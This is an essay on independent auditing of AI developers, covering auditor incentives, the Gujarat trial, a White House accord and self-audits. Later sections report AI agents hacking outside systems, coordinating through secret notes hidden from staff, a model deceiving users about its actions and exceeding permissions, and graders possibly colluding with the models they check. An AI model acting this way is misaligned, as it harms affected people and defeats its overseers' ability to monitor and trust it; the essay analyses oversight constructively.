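1. Bob's code is 7310. He picks a random number, 4222, and sends it to Alice.
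2. He subtracts 4222 from 7310 and sends the remainder, 3088, to the third party.
3. Alice splits her own code in the same way. She sends the random number to Bob and the remainder to the third party.
4. The third party checks both remainders, then forwards Bob's to Alice and Alice's to Bob.
5. Alice adds 4222 and 3088 to get 7310, and Bob does the same with her numbers.

The third party can't work out the code from the remainder alone, because any code could produce that remainder, depending on the random number. (If the subtraction gives a negative result, the sender adds 10,000.) Real codes are far longer, because anyone with the fingerprint of a four-digit code could find the code by trying all 10,000 possibilities.

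The third party can still catch a fake without seeing Bob's code. Franklin and Reiter use fingerprints that combine in the same way as the numbers do. Alice gives the third party the fingerprint of the random number that Bob sent her. The third party combines this with Bob's remainder to get the fingerprint that his whole code should have. If it differs from the one Alice expected, the third party stops the exchange.

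A third party acting alone can block the exchange by forwarding nothing, but it gains nothing. If it works with Alice, Bob has no protection. Alice already has 4222, so the third party passes her 3088 and sends Bob nothing. Alice then has Bob's code, and Bob has only half of hers, which is useless to him.

Bob at least knows that something went wrong, but when an auditor colludes with a developer, a hospital receives the favourable report it expected and has no reason to complain. Developers also depend on the auditor not colluding, since an auditor who secretly worked with a rival could hand over their trade secrets.

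Franklin and Reiter could assume that the third party does not collude. In an audit, somebody has to make that assumption believable, which is hardest when the developer picks and pays the auditor. An auditor who expects to lose a client after a harsh report can soften its findings without being asked.

Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a client and clients usually stay for five years, so keeping one is worth $10 million. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor $3 million on average. If a softened report has a 10% chance of being exposed, the penalty must exceed $30 million to make honesty more profitable. A small evaluator might not have that much to lose. It would be cheaper to stop the developer from switching auditors.

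### The trial in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a change of this kind in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since the 1990s, the Indian state of Gujarat had required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state's regulator. The rules set qualifications for auditors and limited how many years in a row one could work for the same plant, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

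The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. The researchers assigned 233 of the plants at random to a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of from the plant.
- A separate team went back to some of the plants and repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
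- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the second team.

The remaining plants kept the old system, and the researchers also sent their own teams to measure what those plants actually emitted. The auditors reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

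Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one. This is strong evidence that false reporting depended on the terms of the work, and not just on the honesty of Gujarat's auditors.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from a regulator that could order plants to close.

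The four changes came largely as a package, so we can't tell from the trial how much each one contributed. Copying only the random assignment, for example, can't be expected to produce the full effect.

### Six clients and few auditors

The central pool is the part of the Gujarat system that an AI market could adopt most easily. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their size, and the fund could pay auditors a fee that does not depend on the result. The pool matters more with six large developers than with hundreds of plants, because each client provides a larger share of an auditor's income. If clients pay equal fees, an auditor that works for three of the six developers loses a third of its income when one leaves, compared with a twelfth for an auditor with twelve clients.

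If an industry body ran the fund, the developers would control the money again. A government office could run it, but may have interests of its own. For example, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the US government's AI testing centre have been reporting informally to a White House office. Insurers or large customers would have better reasons to want accurate reports, but they would have to organise themselves first.

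Random assignment works less well with so few auditors. Suppose four firms can do the work and two of them have recent ties to the developer. The draw is then between the other two, and within a few years both will have worked for the developer. A random draw could also send experts in computer security to examine a model's knowledge of biology. This problem didn't arise in Gujarat, where any qualified team could measure any chimney.

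Re-checks work well for some claims about AI models. A plant's emissions change from day to day, so two honest readings can differ. But a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, and a second team can ask it the same questions under the same conditions months later. If the first auditor reported that the model failed a test but it passes the second time, someone has to explain the difference.

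Paying auditors a bonus for accuracy requires a correct answer to compare theirs with. A test score has one, or nearly so, that a second team can measure, but no team can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. If auditors were paid to match each other's estimates of that chance, they might learn to give whatever answer they expect from the rest. A bonus for each fault found would reward them for exaggerating.

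Gujarat's plants cut their emissions because they expected a regulator to read the results and act on them. The largest difference for AI audits is that US developers mostly face no such regulator. Changing how developers pay their auditors could make the reports more truthful without changing the models.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the main American commitment on outside auditors, sets none of these terms. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general because Trump prefers that name (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, signed for Meta, and Greg Brockman, the president,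 signed for OpenAI.

The accord is two pages long and commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and are meant to keep models from breaking into other people's systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
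3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which restates the accord at length, the auditor's job is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If the company sets an alarm to go off only in extreme cases, the auditor can truthfully confirm that it works as intended, even if it is far too insensitive. The auditor's job under the accord does not include judging whether the controls are strict enough or whether the company should release the model.

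Each company chooses its own auditors, who report to a committee of its board. The signatories nevertheless say the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. Customers would need to see the auditors' report, or at least a fair summary, to know how much confidence the technology deserves.

Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it morally binding and, as Mascellino reports, told journalists that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn its steps into law later.

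The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable that the companies had agreed with its AI task force. Stan lists SpaceX among the six companies in place of xAI, which SpaceX had bought. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims for the board committee to meet to review compliance. The White House timetable sets no deadline for the auditors' work.

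Under these dates, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the minimum standards that the auditor will presumably check. An auditor hired that early could criticise weak standards before the company adopts them, but it could also end up helping to write the standards and then checking its own work.

Four weeks is also a short time to find a qualified auditor, agree on access and deal with conflicts of interest. Companies that already work with an evaluator have an advantage. Anthropic has a METR team in its offices, and the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so METR might count. But METR looks mainly at dangerous abilities and whether models pursue aims of their own, and the accord also covers controls against biological and chemical weapons.

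### What "independent" leaves out

The accord requires an independent auditor but does not define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also does not say who is qualified or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Her example is a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and writes a favourable report on controls it helped to design. She runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, and would probably gain from rules that required accreditation, but the accord does leave these questions open.

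Qualifications are hard to define because an AI audit needs two kinds of skill. Technical evaluators know how to get a model to show what it can do, and assurance firms know how to test whether an organisation follows its own procedures. Desai argues that having one skill does not qualify anyone to do work that requires the other. She also warns that expensive requirements could shut out smaller developers. In a recent joint scheme, the American accountants' professional body and the company AIUC combine a standard examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

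Evaluators have proposed their own definition of independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter in September 2026 that more than 100 people have signed. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) covers evaluators who work inside a company. No frontier developer should own or govern these evaluators or have "other significant commercial business" with them, and they should accept no payment or reward that depends on what they find. They should also keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.

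These conditions would rule out the firm in Desai's example if its design work was a significant contract. They could also affect evaluators that sell products, such as Apollo Research, which offers a monitoring tool called Watcher. If a developer bought Watcher on a large scale, Apollo might have to choose between selling to that developer and evaluating it.

The letter does not stop a developer from choosing its evaluator or paying a flat fee. A flat fee doesn't depend on this year's findings, but the evaluator's chance of being hired again next year does. Evaluators that take no money from developers have a similar problem. METR has funded itself mainly through donations and has declined payment from developers for its evaluations, but it needs access to their models, which they can withdraw.

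In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the Forum's longer standard on independence, does not address developers using future access to influence a current evaluation. He also finds that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

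He illustrates the gaps with a brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with a grant from the father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with shares to replace those he gave up. The brother has an obvious conflict of interest, even though he no longer owns or works for the company.

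Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, reports that many of the Forum's members get funding from the same network of donors linked to effective altruism, and that people move between these organisations and the AI companies. For example, the chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

Such ties exist partly because the field is new. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them learned it at a developer. A rule against hiring anyone who had worked for a developer would leave very few auditors. Bak-Coleman also dismisses the idea that AI might destroy humanity, which many of these evaluators take seriously, so he objects partly to their views and not only to who pays them. His evidence shows that the evaluators have reasons to be biased, but to show that their reports are biased, he would need to compare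 the reports with the truth, as the Gujarat researchers did. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report in October is some evidence, though not proof, that METR hasn't been captured.

A waiting period would deal with part of the problem and still leave enough qualified people to do audits. An auditor could, for example, bar staff from evaluating a company they had worked for in the past two years, and from taking a job there for a year after the audit. That would rule out the sister's offer, but it would do little about friendships or a shared view of the risks.

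### The rules in law

A 2021 New York City law requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias. Under the city's rules, an auditor is not independent if it has helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. It also cannot work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either, at any point during the audit.

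The employer or vendor still picks and pays the auditor. The restrictions on jobs and investments apply only during the audit, so an auditor could join the company a week later. Bak-Coleman found a similar gap in AEF-1.

A more basic weakness of the New York law is that employers have a lot of freedom to decide that their software isn't a hiring tool the law covers. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found bias audits on only 18. Because of that freedom, the researchers could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, uses the law as an example of an audit requirement too narrow to change much. The group supports outside assessment in principle but warns that a badly designed system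 could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

A company with a clean audit can cite it after an accident, even if the auditor never looked at what went wrong. This is a danger under the White House accord, because a developer could announce that it had hired an auditor months before the auditor found anything.

The European Union's code of practice goes further on qualifications. Developers who sign it agree to have their riskiest models evaluated by independent outsiders with expertise in the risk being tested, experience of evaluating models and good information security. A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer looks early for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. The code suggests a public call, open for 20 working days, as one way to look.

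That second exemption is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help the market grow. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these rules, and Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. The European Commission's powers to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models apply from August 2026.

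California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to explain publicly how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to use any. It also sets no test of independence for those they do use. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly independent audit, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 would let evaluators work without a licence, according to The Next Web's report on the leaked text. Licensing is one way to decide who is qualified, and it lets a regulator revoke the licence of an auditor who lies. But because evaluation methods are changing quickly, a licence based on today's methods could keep out people with better ones.

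The table sets these rules beside those for the accounts of American listed companies.

| Rules | Status | Who chooses the auditor | Limits on conflicts of interest | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Developer | "Independent", undefined | Undefined |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter | Proposal, September 2026 | Developer | No ownership or control, no other significant business, no pay tied to findings | Deep technical expertise |
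| New York City hiring law | In force | Employer or vendor | No role in the tool; no job or significant financial interest during the audit | No licence |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, linked to binding law | Developer | "Independent" | Expertise, experience and security |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developer, if it uses one | None | None |
| US company accounts | In force | Committee of the board | Bans on many other services; waiting period for some jobs | Licensed and registered accountants |

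### When clients pay and a regulator watches

Financial auditing provides the best argument for letting the client pay. Listed companies have paid their own auditors for generations, and investors still rely on the results. The company has the money and needs the audit, and an auditor who stays for several years learns where the company's problems are likely to be. If investors had to pay directly, each would have a reason to let the others pay.

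American law now backs up the auditor's good character with rules and inspections. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding debts that Andersen had failed to report. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. It bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and makes a committee of each company's independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. The lead partner on an audit must hand over to another partner after five years. If a member of the audit team takes a senior financial job at the client, the firm generally has to wait a year before auditing that client again. The Act also created a public body that inspects auditors.

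Companies pay their own auditors, but under a good deal of outside control. Credit ratings show what can happen with less control. Until the 1970s, American rating agencies charged the investors who used their ratings. Moody's began to charge the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, found that while only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher on average than Standard & Poor's did. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's.

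Ratings rose when issuers started paying for them, a change that suited the issuers. The higher ratings aren't necessarily wrong, since an agency that works with the issuer may learn good news that others miss.

Having a regulator isn't enough. Gujarat's regulator received the false reports every year and could bar dishonest auditors, but until the trial it didn't routinely check whether the auditors' readings were accurate. The defence of client-paid auditing therefore holds when somebody regularly tests the auditors' work and can punish them for it. Nobody does this for AI auditors in the United States.

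The accord's fourth layer resembles one part of the financial system, since it requires an independent board committee that hears from the auditor directly. The companies could easily strengthen this layer by letting the committee choose the auditor, set the fee and decide whether to renew the contract. The managers responsible for releasing a model would then have less power over the auditor.

Such a committee would still represent the wrong people for some purposes. In a financial audit, the relying parties are mainly investors, and directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so the committee and the relying parties want roughly the same thing. In an AI audit, the relying parties include people who own no shares and may never use the product. A release may be worth the risk for shareholders, who can lose only what they invested, but not for everyone else. At Meta, Zuckerberg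 also controls most of the votes that elect the directors.

Inviting evaluators inside a company does not change who selects them. When Anthropic announced METR's new access in October, Aswad questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether the company's approach would produce meaningful oversight. Apollo Research welcomes embedded evaluation in general, but warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. A developer that chooses the evaluator and decides what to do about the findings controls all three of these conditions.

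Without waiting for Congress, insurers and government buyers could do more than decide whose audits they accept. An insurer could pick the auditor for each developer it covers, and a government department could write a similar rule into its contracts, along with a waiting period for staff who move between auditor and developer. The developer could still pay, as the Gujarat plants might have done through a levy, so long as it had no say in hiring or rehiring the auditor.

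## When the developer is its own auditor

A developer that checks its own claims has no auditor to choose or pay, and it shares its secrets with nobody. To see what relying parties lose, put Alice in the lawyer's place in Schneier's car sale:

1. Alice gives the title to herself.
2. Bob gives his cheque to Alice.
3. Alice deposits the cheque.
4. Alice waits for the agreed period and then gives the title to Bob. If the cheque fails to clear, she shows herself the proof and keeps the title.

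The first step now does nothing. Alice is slightly safer than before because she no longer depends on a lawyer to return the title. Bob had relied on the lawyer to hold the title while the cheque cleared and then hand it over. He now relies on Alice for both, and once the cheque clears she has his money as well as the title. If she stops there, she gains the price of a car. The lawyer, on a fixed fee, had no reason to cheat Bob at that point, and Schneier adds that lawyers who misuse escrow accounts face almost certain disbarment.

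With the lawyer, Bob knew he would get the title if the lawyer was honest. With Alice in the lawyer's role, he has to rely on her honesty, which is what he wanted to establish in the first place, so he is no better protected than if he had handed her the cheque directly.

Similarly, when a developer audits its own model, the safety report's claim changes from "if the auditor is honest, this model passed its tests" to "if the developer is honest, this model passed its tests". A hospital that already distrusted the developer has little reason to trust it after reading the report. The report is still useful to a hospital that thinks the developer is honest but fallible, because a developer can sincerely believe that its model is safe and then learn from a test that it isn't.

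### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can measure the loss. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose 90% of new models are safe. An independent auditor passes 95% of the safe models and 20% of the dangerous ones. A developer that audits itself passes 99.9% of the safe models and 90% of the dangerous ones, because it hardly ever fails a good model and usually finds a reason to release a bad one. After a pass from the independent auditor, the chance that the model is safe is

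(0.9 × 0.95) ÷ (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.855 ÷ 0.875 = 97.7%.

After a pass from the developer, it is

(0.9 × 0.999) ÷ (0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.8991 ÷ 0.9891 = 90.9%.

The table applies the same rates to 10,000 models, of which 9,000 are safe and 1,000 are dangerous.

| | Independent auditor | Self-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models passed | 8,550 | 8,991 |
| Dangerous models passed | 200 | 900 |
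| Chance that a passed model is safe | 97.7% | 90.9% |
| Safe models failed | 450 | 9 |
| Dangerous models failed | 800 | 100 |
| Chance that a failed model is dangerous | 64% | 91.7% |

If a hospital was 90% confident that the model was safe, a pass from the developer's own audit lowers its estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous only from 10% to 9.1%. A pass from the independent auditor would have lowered it to 2.3%.

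A failure, unlike a pass, is stronger evidence when it comes from the developer. If the developer fails its own model, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 10% to 91.7%. If the independent auditor fails it, the chance rises only to 64%, because more than a third of that auditor's failures are false alarms. The developer raises very few false alarms, but it also catches only 100 of the 1,000 dangerous models.

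An audit result is stronger evidence the more likely it is for one kind of model than for the other. The developer passes safe models only 1.11 times as often as dangerous ones, so its pass is weak evidence of safety. The independent auditor passes safe models 4.75 times as often. The developer fails dangerous models 100 times as often as safe ones, compared with 16 times for the independent auditor.

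A defender of self-audit would dispute the assumption that the developer passes 90% of dangerous models. Brundage and colleagues write that companies "grading their own homework" have a chequered record in many industries, but that doesn't give a figure for AI. Suppose instead that an honest developer passes only 5% of dangerous models because it knows its model well, and that a dishonest one passes them all. The developer's pass would then be worth as much as the independent auditor's if the hospital were about 83% sure the developer was honest.

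The 83% has to hold for developers whose model is dangerous, and those developers have something to hide. A company with a good reputation may seem able to reach it, but a record of telling the truth about safe models doesn't show that the company would tell the truth about a dangerous one.

### Why admissions carry more weight

A developer that audits its own model can sell it after passing it, whether or not the model is safe, so the public can expect a pass either way. Failing the model would reduce the developer's sales and help its rivals, so it has little reason to do so unless the fault is real. American courts apply the same reasoning to second-hand statements. They generally exclude them, but if the speaker cannot testify, they may admit a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

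An admission is therefore more credible the more a developer gives up by making it. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that, after its own tests, it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, which was expensive. But customers also learned from the statement that a very powerful model was on its way, so the pause is better evidence than the statement.

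A developer can sometimes admit a serious risk with little harm to itself. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's sale of shares. In it, the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and also set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A company that sells shares has a legal reason to list every serious risk, because investors find it harder to sue over a danger they were told about. A lawyer would probably have advised including the warning even if Anthropic's managers thought the danger remote.

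A developer's reassurance about its own safety is weak evidence even when it is true. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's decision in August to pause some of its work with Anthropic's insistence, a few days earlier, that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic may well have been right, and METR later agreed that the risk was low, though it did not agree with most of Anthropic's argument. But investors expected both companies to go public, and a company with the same plans and poor safeguards would have wanted to make the same statement.

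### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, confirmed on 28 September 2026, is the best recent evidence that a developer can judge its own product strictly. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model had been due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding tool. It was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help, so the company had a commercial reason to release it.

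OpenAI's researchers had found in internal tests that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting back to the user, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

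This is an admission in the strict sense. OpenAI named its product's faults and gave up the product when it was about to sell it, a day before its annual conference for software developers. Relying parties can be fairly confident that the faults were real.

The decision is also evidence about how strictly OpenAI tests. Suppose a hospital had thought OpenAI equally likely to be strict, failing 80% of dangerous models, or lax, failing only 10%. If GPT-6.1 Astra was dangerous, the announcement raises the chance that OpenAI is strict from 50% to 89%. A pass from OpenAI then becomes stronger evidence of safety. With the same 90% starting chance that a model is safe, and a tester that hardly ever fails a safe model, the chance that the next model to pass is safe rises from 94.2% to 97.0%, which is most of the way to the figure for a pass from the independent auditor.

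There are reasons to be more cautious than this calculation implies. GPT-6.1 Astra was an update to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier the same month, so the company still had a new model to sell. Shelving a flagship model with no replacement would have cost far more, and OpenAI might have been less strict in that case. Zeff calls it rare for a major developer to drop a release over safety. That could mean that nearly all the other models were good enough, or that developers released some that were not.

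OpenAI also sets the standard for its own models. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). The main party able to say whether that model met the standard GPT-6.1 Astra missed is OpenAI, which wanted to release it.

### What only the developer can do

The shelving depended on knowledge that an outsider would have struggled to get. OpenAI could compare the new model with its predecessor because it had tested both and knew how it had trained them. An evaluator given only a week and one version of the model might have seen some deceptive answers without knowing that the problem was getting worse.

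Developers can also act much faster than outside auditors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. As of 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while the company ran smaller experiments to check its safeguards. Only OpenAI could have stopped the training, though an auditor could have recommended all these steps.

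The monitoring that OpenAI introduced at the same time would be difficult for an outsider to run. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step as it produces text. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Alerts about a critical security boundary go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to halt the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Few audit contracts would let an outside firm read a model's internal activity continuously, and an annual audit would come months too late.

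OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model runs it covers, more than a company would need if it only wanted to look careful.

The law gives developers a further reason to be truthful. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, which is small for these companies. If the chance of detection were 5%, the expected fine would be at most $50,000 per violation. Investors who bought shares because of a false statement could sue for far more, so this legal risk should grow once a developer goes public.

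Reputation also encourages a developer to audit itself honestly, though less reliably than it keeps the lawyer honest in Schneier's example. A developer whose self-audit turns out to be false loses some customers, but nobody can take away its right to operate, as happens to a lawyer who steals from clients.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

A developer's full access to its own records does not help if nobody checks them. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving each other secret notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. OpenAI had every record it needed to find the board, but by its own account it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every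 run in which a model could use tools. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune that tracking agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring".

Even when a developer's staff see a danger, its managers may discount it and carry on as before. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

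OpenAI then released six incident reports on 16 September. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as the first under a new disclosure framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. A month later, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. The total by then was 19, most of them from May or June.

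In OpenAI's best-known incident, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, and the government did not hear of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, the people responsible for the portal did not have OpenAI's account of how the agent got in, and patients would have gone unwarned if the effects had been serious.

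An outsider can't easily tell from a delay like this whether a developer knew and kept quiet or hadn't noticed. An independent auditor with a duty to report would remedy deliberate silence, but could help with an oversight only by looking where the developer hadn't, for instance by asking for a list of every kind of run that nobody monitored.

Relying parties can believe what OpenAI discloses because the disclosures are admissions. But readers may also take a list of 19 incidents as reassurance that there were no others. OpenAI chose what counted as an incident, searched its own logs and decided which cases were "critical", so the number is best read as a minimum. A company that searched less carefully, or published less, would have a shorter list and might look safer.

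When developers report on themselves, if customers and regulators punish OpenAI for the 19 cases it published but leave alone a rival that has published none, every developer has a reason to search less thoroughly. Requiring all developers to search and report would reduce that penalty, because a developer that reported nothing would also have to explain why.

### When the grader is the developer's own model

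Developers increasingly leave checking to AI models, usually their own. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. These figures rest on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the company developed both the model being assessed and the models that assessed it, and also published the result.

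It is unclear whether Anthropic would want such a figure to be high or low. Investors may see a high number as proof that Claude is valuable, while a regulator may see it as a warning that AI research is becoming automated. Whether the estimate is high or low is therefore little help in deciding how far to believe it, and readers need to know how accurate the grader is.

Small errors by the grader can noticeably change the reported share. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Claude actually led 20% of the work, and that the grader recognised 98% of those cases but also credited Claude with 8% of the work that people had led. The reported share would be 0.20 × 98% + 0.80 × 8% = 26%, and nearly a quarter of that would be work that people had led.

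The February figure limits how much of the August figure grader error could explain. A grader that wrongly credited Claude with 8% of human-led work would have produced a figure of about 8% in February even if Claude had led nothing, but Anthropic reported less than 1%. An error that large could explain part of the August figure only if the grader had changed since February or the work had become harder to judge. Running the same grader on both months would rule out a change in the grader. To check whether the work had become harder to judge, people who don't work for Anthropic could rate a random sample of the same projects and compare their ratings with the grader's.

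This kind of checking becomes harder when the question is whether a model is safe. If a developer trains two models on similar data with similar methods, the models may share blind spots. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful actions. Both will miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they fail on the same actions. In that case, the second model adds confidence without catching any more harmful actions. Anthropic's monitor showed a related weakness when it apparently accepted Mythos 5's written explanation of its own actions.

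A worse possibility is that the grader is misaligned and covers for the model it grades. Cryptographers would call this collusion. The two models could collude without any prior agreement, because they could have acquired the same aims in training. Even an honest developer could then publish a false result. In the car sale, it would be as if Alice had built a machine to act as the lawyer, and neither she nor Bob could be sure what it would do with the title.

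Developers have little choice but to automate this work, because nobody can read hundreds of millions of transcripts. They use their own models for it, since a company may not want to send its secrets to a rival's model. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, "including defending against other models". Somebody else should therefore check the developer's claim that these graders are accurate, as an inspector checks a shop's scales. The auditor doesn't have to regrade every transcript, but does need test cases that the developer didn't supply.

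### Between a self-audit and an independent one

Most real arrangements fall between Alice checking herself and a stranger checking everything. Four common ones restore different parts of what Bob lost.

| Arrangement | What it restores | What relying parties still take on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | A check by people who did not build the model | That managers listen, and that the published report matches the findings |
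| Board committee | Someone above the managers who can act on bad news | The facts that reach the committee |
| Outsider using the developer's tests | Honest reporting of the results | That the tests would reveal a danger |
| Published tests that anyone can rerun | The ability to catch a false result | Anything the tests leave out, and models that outsiders cannot use |

An internal audit team is best at finding honest mistakes. Its members have insiders' access and knowledge but don't have to defend their own design. But they work for the company that wants the release, and even a correct finding may achieve little, as with the warnings that OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed. For Bob, this is like having Alice's bookkeeper hold the title, which helps if Alice is forgetful but not if she is dishonest.

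A board committee, which the White House accord also requires, can help when managers ignore their own staff. It has some of the lawyer's power to withhold the title, since a board can overrule a chief executive, but very little of the lawyer's knowledge, since directors rarely run tests and depend on what others tell them. The committee is therefore much more useful if the internal team can report to it directly.

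If an outsider runs the developer's tests, relying parties no longer have to trust the developer to report its scores truthfully, but they still have to trust its choice of tests. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being safe before testing, and the developer's test passes 95% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones. A pass raises the chance that the model is safe to only 93.4%, however honest the outsider is. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own measures and criteria, instead of confirming that a company met the ones it chose.

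Even when outsiders take part, the developer can still produce most of the published evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter of about 24 pages on whether the model behaves as intended, of which roughly the last three cover outside evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research. Page counts are a crude measure, since a short outside test can be worth more than a long one by the developer. But a reader who saw only that outsiders had evaluated the model could easily overestimate how much of the evaluation they did.

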